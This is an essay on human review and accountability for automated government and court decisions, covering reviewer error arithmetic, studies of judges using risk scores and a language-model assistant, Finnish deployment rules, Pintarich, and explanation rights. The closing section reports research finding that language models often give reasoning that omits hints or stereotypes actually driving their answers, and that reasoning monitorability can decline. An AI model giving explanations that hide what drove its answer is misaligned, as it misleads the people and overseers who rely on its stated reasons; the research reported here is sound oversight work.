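
### When review adds errors

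Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. Reviewers check every case. They correct 30% of the errors and wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, so they fix 150 errors and create 190 new ones. This leaves 540 wrong decisions, an error rate of 5.4%.

The reviewers wrongly overturn only 2% of correct decisions, but this can still introduce many errors because there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one.

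To find the general condition, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is the errors they miss plus the errors they create:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review makes this lower than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*. Provided *w* is above zero, this is the same as:

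*c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

With a 5% error rate, the right-hand side is 19, but the left-hand side is only 15 for these reviewers. To reduce the total number of errors, they would have to correct more than 38% of the system's errors or wrongly overturn fewer than about 1.6% of its correct decisions. They would improve a system that was wrong in more than 6.25% of cases.

If the system's error rate fell to 1%, review would improve accuracy only if the share of errors that reviewers corrected was more than 99 times the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturned. Reviewers who wrongly overturned 2% of correct decisions would add more errors than they removed, even if they caught every error the system made. Better software therefore makes universal review harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, but some laws require the same review however good the system is.

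More than half of the reviewers' changes have to be right. In the example, 150 of 340 (44%) are right. An agency could estimate this share by having experts re-examine a sample of the changes.

The calculation assumes that each case has two possible outcomes, one of them correct, and that all errors are equally bad. It also assumes that reviewers perform equally well whatever the system's error rate, and that their presence does not change how anyone else behaves. The assumption about performance probably makes review look better than it is, because people find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare.

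Review can be worthwhile even if it creates more errors than it corrects, because errors are seldom equally bad. In the example, it would be worthwhile if the benefit of correcting an error were at least 27% greater than the harm of creating one. That could easily be true if reviewers may only turn refusals into approvals, since a wrongly refused claimant may lose her home, while a wrong approval costs the public some money.

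An agency can also review fewer cases. Suppose it can pick out 1,000 doubtful cases that contain 200 of the 500 errors, and the reviewers perform as before.

| | No review | Review of all 10,000 cases | Review of 1,000 doubtful cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 150 | 60 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 0 | 190 | 16 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 500 | 540 | 456 |

Reviewing only the doubtful cases costs less than reviewing every case, and it leaves fewer errors than either alternative. But nobody reviews the 300 errors in the other 9,000 cases unless a random check or an appeal reveals them.

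### What judges do with recommendations

The best evidence on real reviewers comes from bail and sentencing. Most of it is dated because it concerns simple risk scores that predate language models.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to a striking event.

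So most of these judges would have failed the test in the arithmetic, though a few would have passed it easily. An agency could use planted cases to find its best reviewers and give them the work. This is harder for a court, because judicial independence usually bars anyone from choosing a judge for a case based on her past results.

Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first circulated in 2019, examined what happened when Virginia gave sentencing judges risk scores. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

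This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are especially likely to reoffend. If the only goal is to prevent crime, this leniency is a mistake. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable. Counting the errors in a set of overrides therefore requires first deciding what the sentences are for.

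In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a pretrial risk score in randomly selected cases. Random selection avoids another difficulty, which is that judges who choose to rely on a score may differ from those who don't. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2024) uses the trial to compare a judge alone, a judge with the score, and an algorithm alone. It counts a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or did not impose it on someone who then misbehaved.

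Nobody can observe how a defendant who had to pay cash bail would have behaved if released without it. But the two groups of defendants were formed at random, so they should contain about the same share of people who would behave well. If judges with the score spare more of these people from cash bail, they must be wrongly imposing it on fewer. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found that the scores did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score or with a language model made the decisions worse.

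This result seems to conflict with Angelova et al.'s findings and with the New York simulations, in which an algorithm predicted much better than judges. But the Wisconsin tool was a simple points score, the studies measured different things, and the language model was early by 2026 standards. An agency therefore cannot assume that either judges or machines are generally more accurate, and has to test its own tool with its own staff.

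Dyevre (2026) reviews this literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The bail studies suggest little blind trust in machines, since many judges disagreed with the algorithm, but they often did so in the wrong cases.

Experiments in the Netherlands by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) also found no automation bias. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment they followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, a pattern called selective adherence. This would be a serious problem for review because it would leave biased errors in place. The pattern did not reappear among civil servants, but they were tested just after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them cautious.

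A draft ruling may influence a judge more than a score does. She can compare a score with her own impression of the defendant, but a finished draft lets her rule without forming one. American judges have withdrawn rulings because of made-up quotes, which is consistent with this, though nobody knows how many drafts judges checked and corrected without attracting attention.

### Judges with language models

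*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with judges in Pakistan. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts into three groups. One group of 1,197 received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the assistant but only a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took the general course without the assistant.

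For each question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and gives the ten best-matching passages to an OpenAI GPT-4 model. Its answers cite these passages in footnotes that the judge can open, which makes false claims about precedent easier to catch.

Courts with more trained users closed more cases. At the median level, where about a fifth of a district's judges had the assistant and the training, the estimated increase is 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per closed case fell very slightly. In blind comparisons, a language model rated trained judges' later opinions better than their earlier ones in about 59% of pairs, against 42% in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of these comparisons, and their judgments matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's.

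The 6.3% increase is surprisingly large. If all of it came from the fifth of judges who had the assistant, each of them must have closed nearly a third more cases. Their colleagues may have benefited indirectly, or something else may have changed in those districts. This part of the study can't rule out either explanation, because it compares districts rather than individual judges and covers only one year after the rollout.

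The results do not show whether the judges noticed when JudgeGPT was wrong, and the appeal figures cannot show this either. A litigant who does not realise that a precedent is false has no reason to appeal because of it, and Mehmood and colleagues expect that it may take years to see how many rulings higher courts reverse. A more direct test would be to give judges drafts with known errors and count how many of the errors they find.

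Trained judges sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who had only the general course. Training also shifted their requests from open legal questions, where the answers are hard to verify, towards improving and summarising text. A judge who asks for a clearer version of her own paragraph can see at once whether the meaning has changed. Choosing tasks that are easy to check may improve review more than telling judges to be vigilant.

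### Assistance compared with delegation

Official policy for courts generally treats a judge with an AI assistant as safer than an AI that decides alone. Some legal scholars doubt this assumption. They trace it partly to the hope that a human will catch malfunctions and partly to the legal point that only an appointed judge can decide on behalf of the state. They also suspect that people prefer the middle option, as shoppers do when they avoid both the cheapest and the most expensive version of a product.

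A central objection to human review is that pairing people with machines doesn't necessarily cancel out the weaknesses of either. People expect a machine to reason as they do, so they look for the wrong kinds of mistake. They find errors hardest to spot in tasks they do badly themselves, such as telling whether a witness is lying, which are also the tasks where a machine's help is most tempting. Their attention also declines over time, and they sometimes look straight at contrary evidence without taking it in. Judges who mostly monitor machines may eventually lose the skills they need to check the machines' work.

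If this happens, the judge signs what the machine has decided, and the court has delegated the decision without admitting it. These scholars think this can be more dangerous than open delegation. A legislature that lets software decide debt claims has to pass a law and will probably demand extensive tests. A court that buys an "assistant" may do neither, because the judge is supposed to catch its mistakes. Software that nobody would trust to decide alone can then, in practice, decide cases.

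One proposal is to assign each task to either software or a judge, instead of having both work on it. Software would take over whole tasks that never needed a judge, such as receiving claims, transcribing hearings and anonymising judgments, once the court had tested it on each one. Judges would do the rest without its help. Where the software's contribution could not be separated from the judge's, as with a draft ruling, lawmakers would have to assign the task to one or the other, even if this meant banning AI from it.

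This argument is persuasive about draft rulings but less persuasive as a general claim that assistance is worse. Much of the evidence on fading attention comes from aviation, driving and medicine, whereas the bail judges often overrode a recommendation they should have followed. Lawmakers can also remove much of the extra danger by requiring assistants to be tested as strictly as systems that decide alone. Dividing the tasks between judge and software is hard too, because a transcription error can change the record of what a witness said. Even so, a clean division is a better starting point than a shared draft, because it shows which parts of a ruling depend on human judgment and lets the court test the software's part separately.

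Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, asks whether judges could be the overseers that the AI Act requires, reviewing each output and deciding whether to follow it. After considering judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, Banks concludes that they cannot do this alone. A judge hearing one case at a time can correct a recommendation about one tenant, but she cannot tell if a tool is wrong twice as often about tenants as about landlords.

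*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) also argues against leaving the responsibility with judges, who may lack full control over the systems they use. It recommends dedicated bodies that would combine human review with human involvement in design. Green had already suggested that agencies be required to justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. An agency then couldn't satisfy the law merely by writing that "an official will review each case". It could still produce an artificial justification, so someone outside the agency would need the power to reject it.

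### Dignity and answerability

Defenders of review can accept all of this and reply that review has purposes besides accuracy. Some judges Satterthwaite consulted, for example, thought that only a human verdict respects a defendant's dignity. On this view, a person may be owed a human's attention and a chance to be heard, even if that makes the outcome slightly less reliable. She may also be owed a decision-maker who can answer for the decision.

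In the example, human review leads to 40 more wrong decisions overall per 10,000 cases. Many people might accept that added risk in return for a human's attention to their own case. But the reviewers turn 190 correct decisions into wrong ones, and the people harmed may have preferred the machine. The argument from dignity is therefore strongest when the person concerned has asked for a human.

Human review depends on real attention, because being heard means that what a person says can change the result. Suppose a claimant explains that she missed an interview because her son was in hospital, and the official approves the refusal in 20 seconds without opening her letter. She has not been heard, because the result would have been the same if she had written nothing. A notice telling her that an official has "reviewed" her case misleads her.

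Perfunctory review does slightly more for answerability, since it identifies an official whom a court or parliamentary committee can summon. But she can explain only that she signed because the system recommended it. Verfassungsblog asks whether a human's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. Her presence is almost entirely symbolic, because she cannot justify the refusal and did nothing that could have prevented it.

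When a decision is important enough to reserve for a human, as with asylum, the official should reach her own conclusion before she sees any proposal from the software. For routine decisions, a legislature would do better to let the software decide openly and have reviewers concentrate on doubtful cases and on people who ask for a human. If that cut their caseload from 10,000 to 1,000, the same staff would have about 40 minutes per case instead of four, enough time to open the claimant's letter and call the hospital.

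## Tracing each decision to a responsible person

If software openly decides routine cases, no official signs most of the decisions. To find out who is responsible for a refusal, a person has to work back from the letter, through the data and the program, to the people who put the program into use. The ability to do this is called traceability. Democratic legitimacy depends on it because a court or parliamentary committee can question only people, and first has to find the right ones.

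### Two conditions for human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", tracking and tracing. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but intended the conditions to apply to other automated decisions too.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If a relevant fact had been different, the result would have been different too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A benefits model could make the same mistake by relying on postcodes, and nobody would notice until it refused an eligible woman because she had moved. In adjudication, the reasons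 that matter are mainly the ones the legislature wrote into the statute.

Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She doesn't have to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, what an official knew when she approved the program can make her responsible for a refusal she never saw.

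A system can meet one condition and fail the other. If a minister had parking cases decided by coin toss, every verdict would trace back to him but would not track where anyone had parked. Conversely, a benefits program could keep applying the statute correctly after everyone who understood it had left the agency.

Neither condition requires a human to decide each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that a weapon is under human control only if an operator approves every attack. Their theory therefore supports system-level governance in principle, but it sets a high standard for the people involved. They describe programmers who know a system's weaknesses but think the commander is responsible for its use, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the system. Nobody meets the tracing condition, because no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.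 The same could easily happen between a software supplier and the head of a benefits agency.

### Responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control it. A learning machine develops behaviour that its maker did not foresee and its operator cannot inspect, so Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept the gap.

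Tracing narrows the gap in responsibility, since deploying an unpredictable system is itself a choice. But suppose an agency tests a model thoroughly, publishes its 1% error rate and deploys it with parliament's approval. About one claimant in a hundred then gets a wrong decision, although nobody was careless. A careful judge can also make a reasonable mistake, and the usual remedy is to correct the ruling without punishing the judge. A legislature can likewise provide correction and compensation for software errors, since neither requires finding someone at fault, but the claimant still won't find anyone who considered her case and got it wrong.

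The opposite fault is to blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had to fly by hand in a confusing situation after the autopilot disconnected, and who had little practice at this because they usually relied on automation.

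A benefits official with four minutes for each file is in a similar position. Her agency may try to close a responsibility gap by printing her name on every letter, but this only gives the public someone to blame.

### Finland's deployment decisions

Finland had a particular reason to deal with this problem because section 118 of its constitution lets anyone harmed by an official's unlawful act demand that the official be punished and claim damages. *Virkavastuu julkishallinnon muuttuvassa toimintaympäristössä* (Mäntylä, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Finnish government, divides this accountability into criminal liability, liability for damages and liability through administrative procedures. Criminal liability requires an individual who did something wrong.

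Finnish agencies automated decisions for years without settling who was responsible for each one. Hirvonen (2022), in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, recounts that the deputy parliamentary ombudsman examined the fully automated process behind tax decisions after taxpayers complained of errors. According to a committee report of the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, the ombudsman's office and the chancellor of justice found no adequate legal basis for automated procedures at the tax authority and the social insurance agency. Parliament's constitutional law committee had also objected twice to a plan for automated immigration decisions, partly because of concerns about official accountability.

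Siivonen, of the University of Lapland, explains that an official cannot influence the outcome of a single automated decision, so nobody can fairly hold her liable for whether it is lawful. But lawmakers also could not let the constitutional provisions lose their meaning, so they moved the liability from individual decisions to the work of deploying and maintaining the system.

*Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023) amended Finland's law on public information management, effective May 1, 2023. Before an agency automates a procedure, it must document the processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful. The documentation must cover how the procedure avoids discrimination, establishes the facts, hears people, and gives reasons. Each document carries the name of the person who approved it, who must check that its content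 is lawful.

The agency must also name someone responsible for quality assurance, which includes checking before launch that the procedure matches its documentation. It must name someone to monitor quality and deal with errors after launch. If an error may affect outcomes, the agency must act without delay and record the error, its effects and the correction.

A formal deployment decision lists these supporting documents, along with the legal basis, the planned start date and who made the decision. The agency publishes it online and must state in each automated administrative decision where the recipient can find it. The agency must make a new deployment decision if a change requires it to reassess whether it may automate the procedure. For at least five years after deciding a case, the agency must be able to show which rules were used to decide it and at which stages a human took part.

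A typical example is PRH's *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2025). In this decision, the Finnish Patent and Registration Office introduced software that imposes a penalty fee on companies that ignore a request to correct their registered details. The first page gives the responsible unit, the start date of January 27, 2025, and the provision of the Trade Register Act that authorises the fee. Unlike Finnish Customs' software, this program imposes sanctions. The general law allows automated sanctions if nothing in the case requires individual judgment.

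*Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotto tapaturmavakuutuksen laiminlyöntiasioissa* (2024), by Valtiokonttori, the State Treasury, concerns the 3,000 to 4,000 decisions the Treasury makes each year on fees for employers who fail to insure their workers against accidents. Its processing rules send cases that need individual judgment to staff. An employer who thinks his case was exceptional therefore has to trace both the rule that set the fee and the rule that kept the case from staff.

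The law also applied to older systems, and agencies had 18 months to make them comply. In PRH's *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2024), the registration office approved a procedure for changes of address that it had automated on November 2, 2009. The approval establishes who is responsible for the procedure now, but it cannot show that anyone checked the rules properly in 2009.

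Criminal liability for these tasks extends to a public body's civil servants and contract employees, but not to a supplier's programmers. Liability is harder to assign when several people share a fault, as they often do. For example, a lawyer might approve an ambiguous rule, a tester might not try an unusual case, and the person monitoring quality might overlook a rise in complaints. Each mistake may be too small to punish, and Finnish law has no joint official liability and no official liability for the agency as a whole. Hirvonen asks whether a person or a legal entity should be accountable. It would be better to hold both accountable, with the public body paying for the harm and individuals facing punishment only for neglecting a duty they could have carried out.

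### Extending the Finnish rules to language models

Finland's law was written for rule-based automation. It defines processing rules as rules that a natural person has drafted in advance, so it does not allow an agency to let a language model make the final decision. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says it uses no learning AI in its automated decisions.

The law still allows agencies to use language models in the process, though. PRH explains that a decision is not automated if its system only prepares a draft, which an officer verifies before making the final decision. An agency could therefore have a language model draft its refusals, and these rules would not require it to publish a deployment decision or name anyone responsible for quality. As a result, the most predictable software has the fullest record. If parliament wants to extend the law, covering drafts would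 be the best first step.

Letting a language model decide would require larger changes. An agency cannot show that a model is lawful by listing the model's rules, so it would have to document the model's task, instructions and errors on test cases. The agency would also have to use a fixed version of the model and make a new deployment decision before accepting a supplier's update.

The five-year duty would also be harder to meet. With rule-based software, the agency can keep the old rules and run a disputed case again. But a supplier may withdraw a language model long before five years have passed. Even if the model is still available and the operator has turned off its deliberate randomness, small differences in how computers group and round calculations can change the text it produces. So the agency would need to store everything the model received and produced for the original decision.

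Liability would change the most. An official who approves a written rule can work out how it will affect a particular claimant, but one who approves a model can predict only how often it will be wrong. It would be fair to punish her for skipping the tests or ignoring warnings, but rarely for one wrong refusal, so the constitutional right to demand punishment would be less useful to a claimant who was wrongly refused.

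### Decisions without a mental process

Australia's social security legislation and section 66 of its Business Names Registration Act 2011 attribute a computer's decisions directly to the authority in charge. The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a provision.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, an authorised officer, typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced and sent a letter that he had not read. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the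 letter in error, and refused to waive most of the interest.

AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that Pintarich argued the office had already used its power to waive the interest and so could not decide the matter again. All three judges agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two still ruled against him, holding that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and had wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much.

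Justice Kerr dissented. He thought an agency should not be able to disown a letter that looks like a decision by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. He also thought the legal concept of a decision must include decisions made without human mental input, and he doubted the majority's expectation that such cases would be rare. On October 17, 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). The institute's commentator thought the debate about what counts as a decision was practically no help in running a modern tax system.

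Kerr had the better argument. Under the majority's test, an agency can more easily go back on a promise if its officer paid no attention to what the computer wrote. The agency might also argue that a fully automated refusal involves no decision for a court to review. An attribution provision prevents this by making the output count as a decision regardless of what anyone was thinking.

Formally naming a department head as responsible for a program's decisions lets a claimant know whom to sue, but it does not give the department head any understanding of the program or a chance to prevent its errors. She is responsible in the fuller sense only if she could have anticipated this kind of error and had the power to stop it.

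Finland comes closer to this because the people it names have specific duties. An agency could still satisfy the wording of the law by giving a junior official 40 documents to approve in an afternoon. The person who signs a deployment decision needs time to read the test results and enough authority to postpone the launch.

### The American judges' signatures

A signature is a good way to assign responsibility when the signer really had control. In July 2025, federal judges Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew rulings that contained made-up quotes. In letters made public that October, they explained that a law clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order, and that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

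The judges had issued the rulings, so they had to withdraw them and explain, and nobody had to work out whether the intern, the clerk or the software company was responsible. This was fair because a judge sets the rules of her own chambers and can refuse to issue an opinion until someone has checked it, whereas a benefits official with a daily quota has no comparable power.

No one could tell from the signatures how the errors had arisen. Wingate at first attributed his errors to clerical mistakes and declined to explain further. The public learned about the AI tools only about three months later, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges about them. If the chambers had kept a record of which tool produced which passage, they could have answered the litigants' questions within a day.

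### The technical record

A useful record of an automated decision has to preserve several things:

- **Input data** as they stood when the system decided the case, because an agency may later correct or overwrite its registers.
- **System version**, since the same facts can lead to a different result after an update.
- **Instructions** given to a language model, including any documents the software retrieved for it. One changed sentence can affect thousands of outputs even though the model itself is the same.
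- **Output** before anyone edited it. Otherwise nobody can separate the system's mistakes from the official's.
- **Human changes**, with the name of the person who made them and the time.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires much less. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must identify the people who verified the results. It sets no such minimum for systems used by courts or benefits agencies.

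Once these duties apply, providers and the organisations that use their systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Finland's five-year requirement is much more realistic for legal decisions. A claimant may need a year to discover that a refusal was wrong, and by then an agency that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence.

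Longer storage carries a risk, because a full record of a sickness claim includes medical details that someone might steal or misuse. An agency can reduce this risk by restricting access and recording who opens each file, but making up for a record that no longer exists is much harder.

### Proving which rule the agency applied

Agencies usually keep their own logs, so even with a complete log, an agency could announce one rule, apply another and alter its records afterwards. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography to prevent this.

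Their basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Suppose an agency refuses an allowance to anyone with a monthly income above €1,400 and wants to keep the limit secret for now:

1. Before deciding any claims, the agency combines the text of the rule with a long, secret random number.
2. It runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string.
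3. After deciding the claims, it gives the rule and the random number to a court or an auditor.
4. The court repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published string.

If the agency had lowered the limit to €1,350 in the meantime, the strings would not match. It is practically impossible to find another rule and number that give the same string, so the agency cannot secretly replace the rule. The random number keeps the rule secret. Without it, anyone who knew the wording could try every limit from €1 to €5,000 and find the one that matched in less than a second.

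Kroll and colleagues combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agency could use such a proof to show a claimant that applying the committed rule to her data produced her result, while keeping the rule secret. This could be valuable for rules that detect fraud. There is seldom a good reason to keep ordinary benefit rules secret, so the agency should publish them.

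These methods prove that the agency followed its announced rule, but they cannot show that the rule was lawful or the data correct. Colorado's 900 incorrect benefit rules would have passed if the state had committed to them in advance. An agency using a language model could commit to the model's parameters and instructions, but proving that a large model produced a particular text takes far more computing than producing it. For these models, it is more practical for the agency to keep a record that an independent body also holds.

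### One refusal from statute to letter

One decision can involve many people and records, as an invented case shows. A statute grants a heating allowance to households that earned less than €4,200 in the last three months. Software decides the claims, and a language model writes the letters. One claimant earned €3,900, including €450 in holiday pay. The software counts the holiday pay twice, arrives at €4,350 and refuses her claim.

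| Step | What happened | Where the trail can break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Parliament set the income limit | Parliament permitted automation in general, but nobody with authority chose to automate this benefit |
| Interpretation | An agency lawyer decided that holiday pay counts as income | She answered in an email that nobody kept |
| Program | A supplier's programmer turned her answer into a rule | Nobody at the agency compared the rule with the answer |
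| Deployment | A director approved the system | The supplier changed the program after she approved it |
| Data | The employer reported the holiday pay separately and also within total wages | The agency stored only the final sum of €4,350 |
| Calculation | The software compared that sum with the limit | Two versions ran that day, and the log does not show which one decided the claim |
| Letter | The language model wrote that the claimant had failed to document her income | The agency did not store the model's instructions or the result it received |
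| Dispatch | An official clicked "send" | The log shows her name but not whether she opened the file |

A misleading explanation in the letter would probably hurt the claimant most. She would send in payslips to prove an income that nobody had questioned, while the double counting remained in the system. If the agency had stored only the final sum, the official who received the payslips might not find the error either.

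The official who clicked "send" is the easiest person to identify, although she had the least to do with the mistake. The director who approved the system is a better candidate if the faulty rule was already in the version she approved. She should have made sure that someone tested the system on a claimant with holiday pay. If the supplier added the rule later, whoever allowed the update into use without a new approval is responsible. Only the program and deployment records can show which happened.

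An agency can find such breaks before a claimant does. Each month it could pick a few decisions at random and ask staff who did not build the system to reconstruct them from the records alone. If they cannot explain where the €4,350 came from, the agency is not keeping enough data.

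## Hearings, reasons and appeals

Staff who reconstruct a decision from an agency's records can find only the errors that show up in them. The woman who lost her heating allowance could quickly show from her payslips that the software had counted her holiday pay twice. Contestation, the ability to challenge a decision and get it changed, lets the agency learn what she knows. It also makes the agency accountable to her directly, as well as to parliament.

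Courts depend on contestation even more than agencies do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, Gentile (2026) concludes that automation cannot fully solve either courts' backlogs or the attacks on their authority, because judicial power requires high standards of participation and contestability.

### What a challenge requires

Someone who wants to challenge an automated decision has to know that a machine made it. Otherwise she will argue that an official weighed her letter unfairly, instead of asking where the software got the two numbers it compared. The GDPR already requires organisations to disclose solely automated decisions with significant effects. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, courts and agencies will also have to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

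A person facing an adverse decision also needs to be heard early enough for the hearing to help. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer certain welfare recipients an oral hearing before it stops their payments. A hearing six months later might lead to the same ruling, but the recipient would have gone without the money in the meantime.

A person who is not given reasons for a decision cannot prepare for a hearing. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. Her Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm, and she could no longer stay in her family home. The contractor did not disclose which factors the algorithm used, so she could not know which ones to dispute. A federal court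 agreed that this violated due process, because there were no "ascertainable standards" and no rationale for her individual result.

The challenge must then reach a human who can decide the case afresh. A court that reviews only legality may send an unlawful decision back to the agency, where the same software could decide it again. A tribunal that can decide afresh considers the evidence itself and replaces the decision with its own. Its members also have an advantage over an official who approves decisions before they go out, because the claimant has told them where to look for the mistake.

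### Rights to an explanation

In the leading European case on explanations, an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on February 27, 2025, that an explanation of such a decision must enable the customer to understand and challenge it, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

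The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can see which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a benefits agency could tell a claimant that she would have received the allowance if her income had been €150 lower.

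If a company thinks an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. The American courts that used COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula, had no comparable rule.

This right comes from the GDPR's provisions on access to personal data and on automated decisions, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains. An agency can therefore avoid it, as it can avoid Article 22, by giving an official a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a human signs them. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her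 health, safety or fundamental rights, she may ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 has weaknesses of its own. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so an agency could argue that its official relied mainly on something else. If a provider successfully claims the exemption for preparatory tasks, its system is not classed as high-risk and the right to an explanation does not apply. The right is also of little use before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems for courts and agencies start to apply. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) pointed out that the draft version did not specify how an organisation should explain a decision, and the final text does not either.

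### Legal justifications and causal accounts

An explanation of an AI system's decision can be a legal justification or an account of what caused the output. A justification for refusing a heating allowance might be that the income limit is €4,200 and the claimant earned €4,350. She can check whether the law sets that limit, whether she earned that amount, and whether the refusal follows from them. A causal account describes what happened inside the system, such as which facts about her changed the result.

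In rule-based software, the steps that produce a refusal also justify it. A language model, however, can write a sound justification for an answer it reached on other grounds. Such an explanation is not faithful, because it does not report what produced the answer. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, treat the explanation rights in the GDPR and the AI Act as tools for contesting decisions, and ask how faithful an explanation has to be to the system's internal behaviour.

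Without looking inside a model, researchers can test whether its written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An earlier paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), found that models gave answers in line with social stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotype.

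A court file is full of potential hints, including the prosecutor's recommendation and the defendant's address. But these tests used simple hints that a model could follow without much thought, and the models are old by 2026 standards. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning revealed misbehaviour much better than watching only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning generally helped. Newer models are not always easier to check, however. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports reduced monitorability, so an observer can rely less on the model's reasoning to detect what it is doing. Courts should not treat a model's reasoning as a record of why it ruled as it did.

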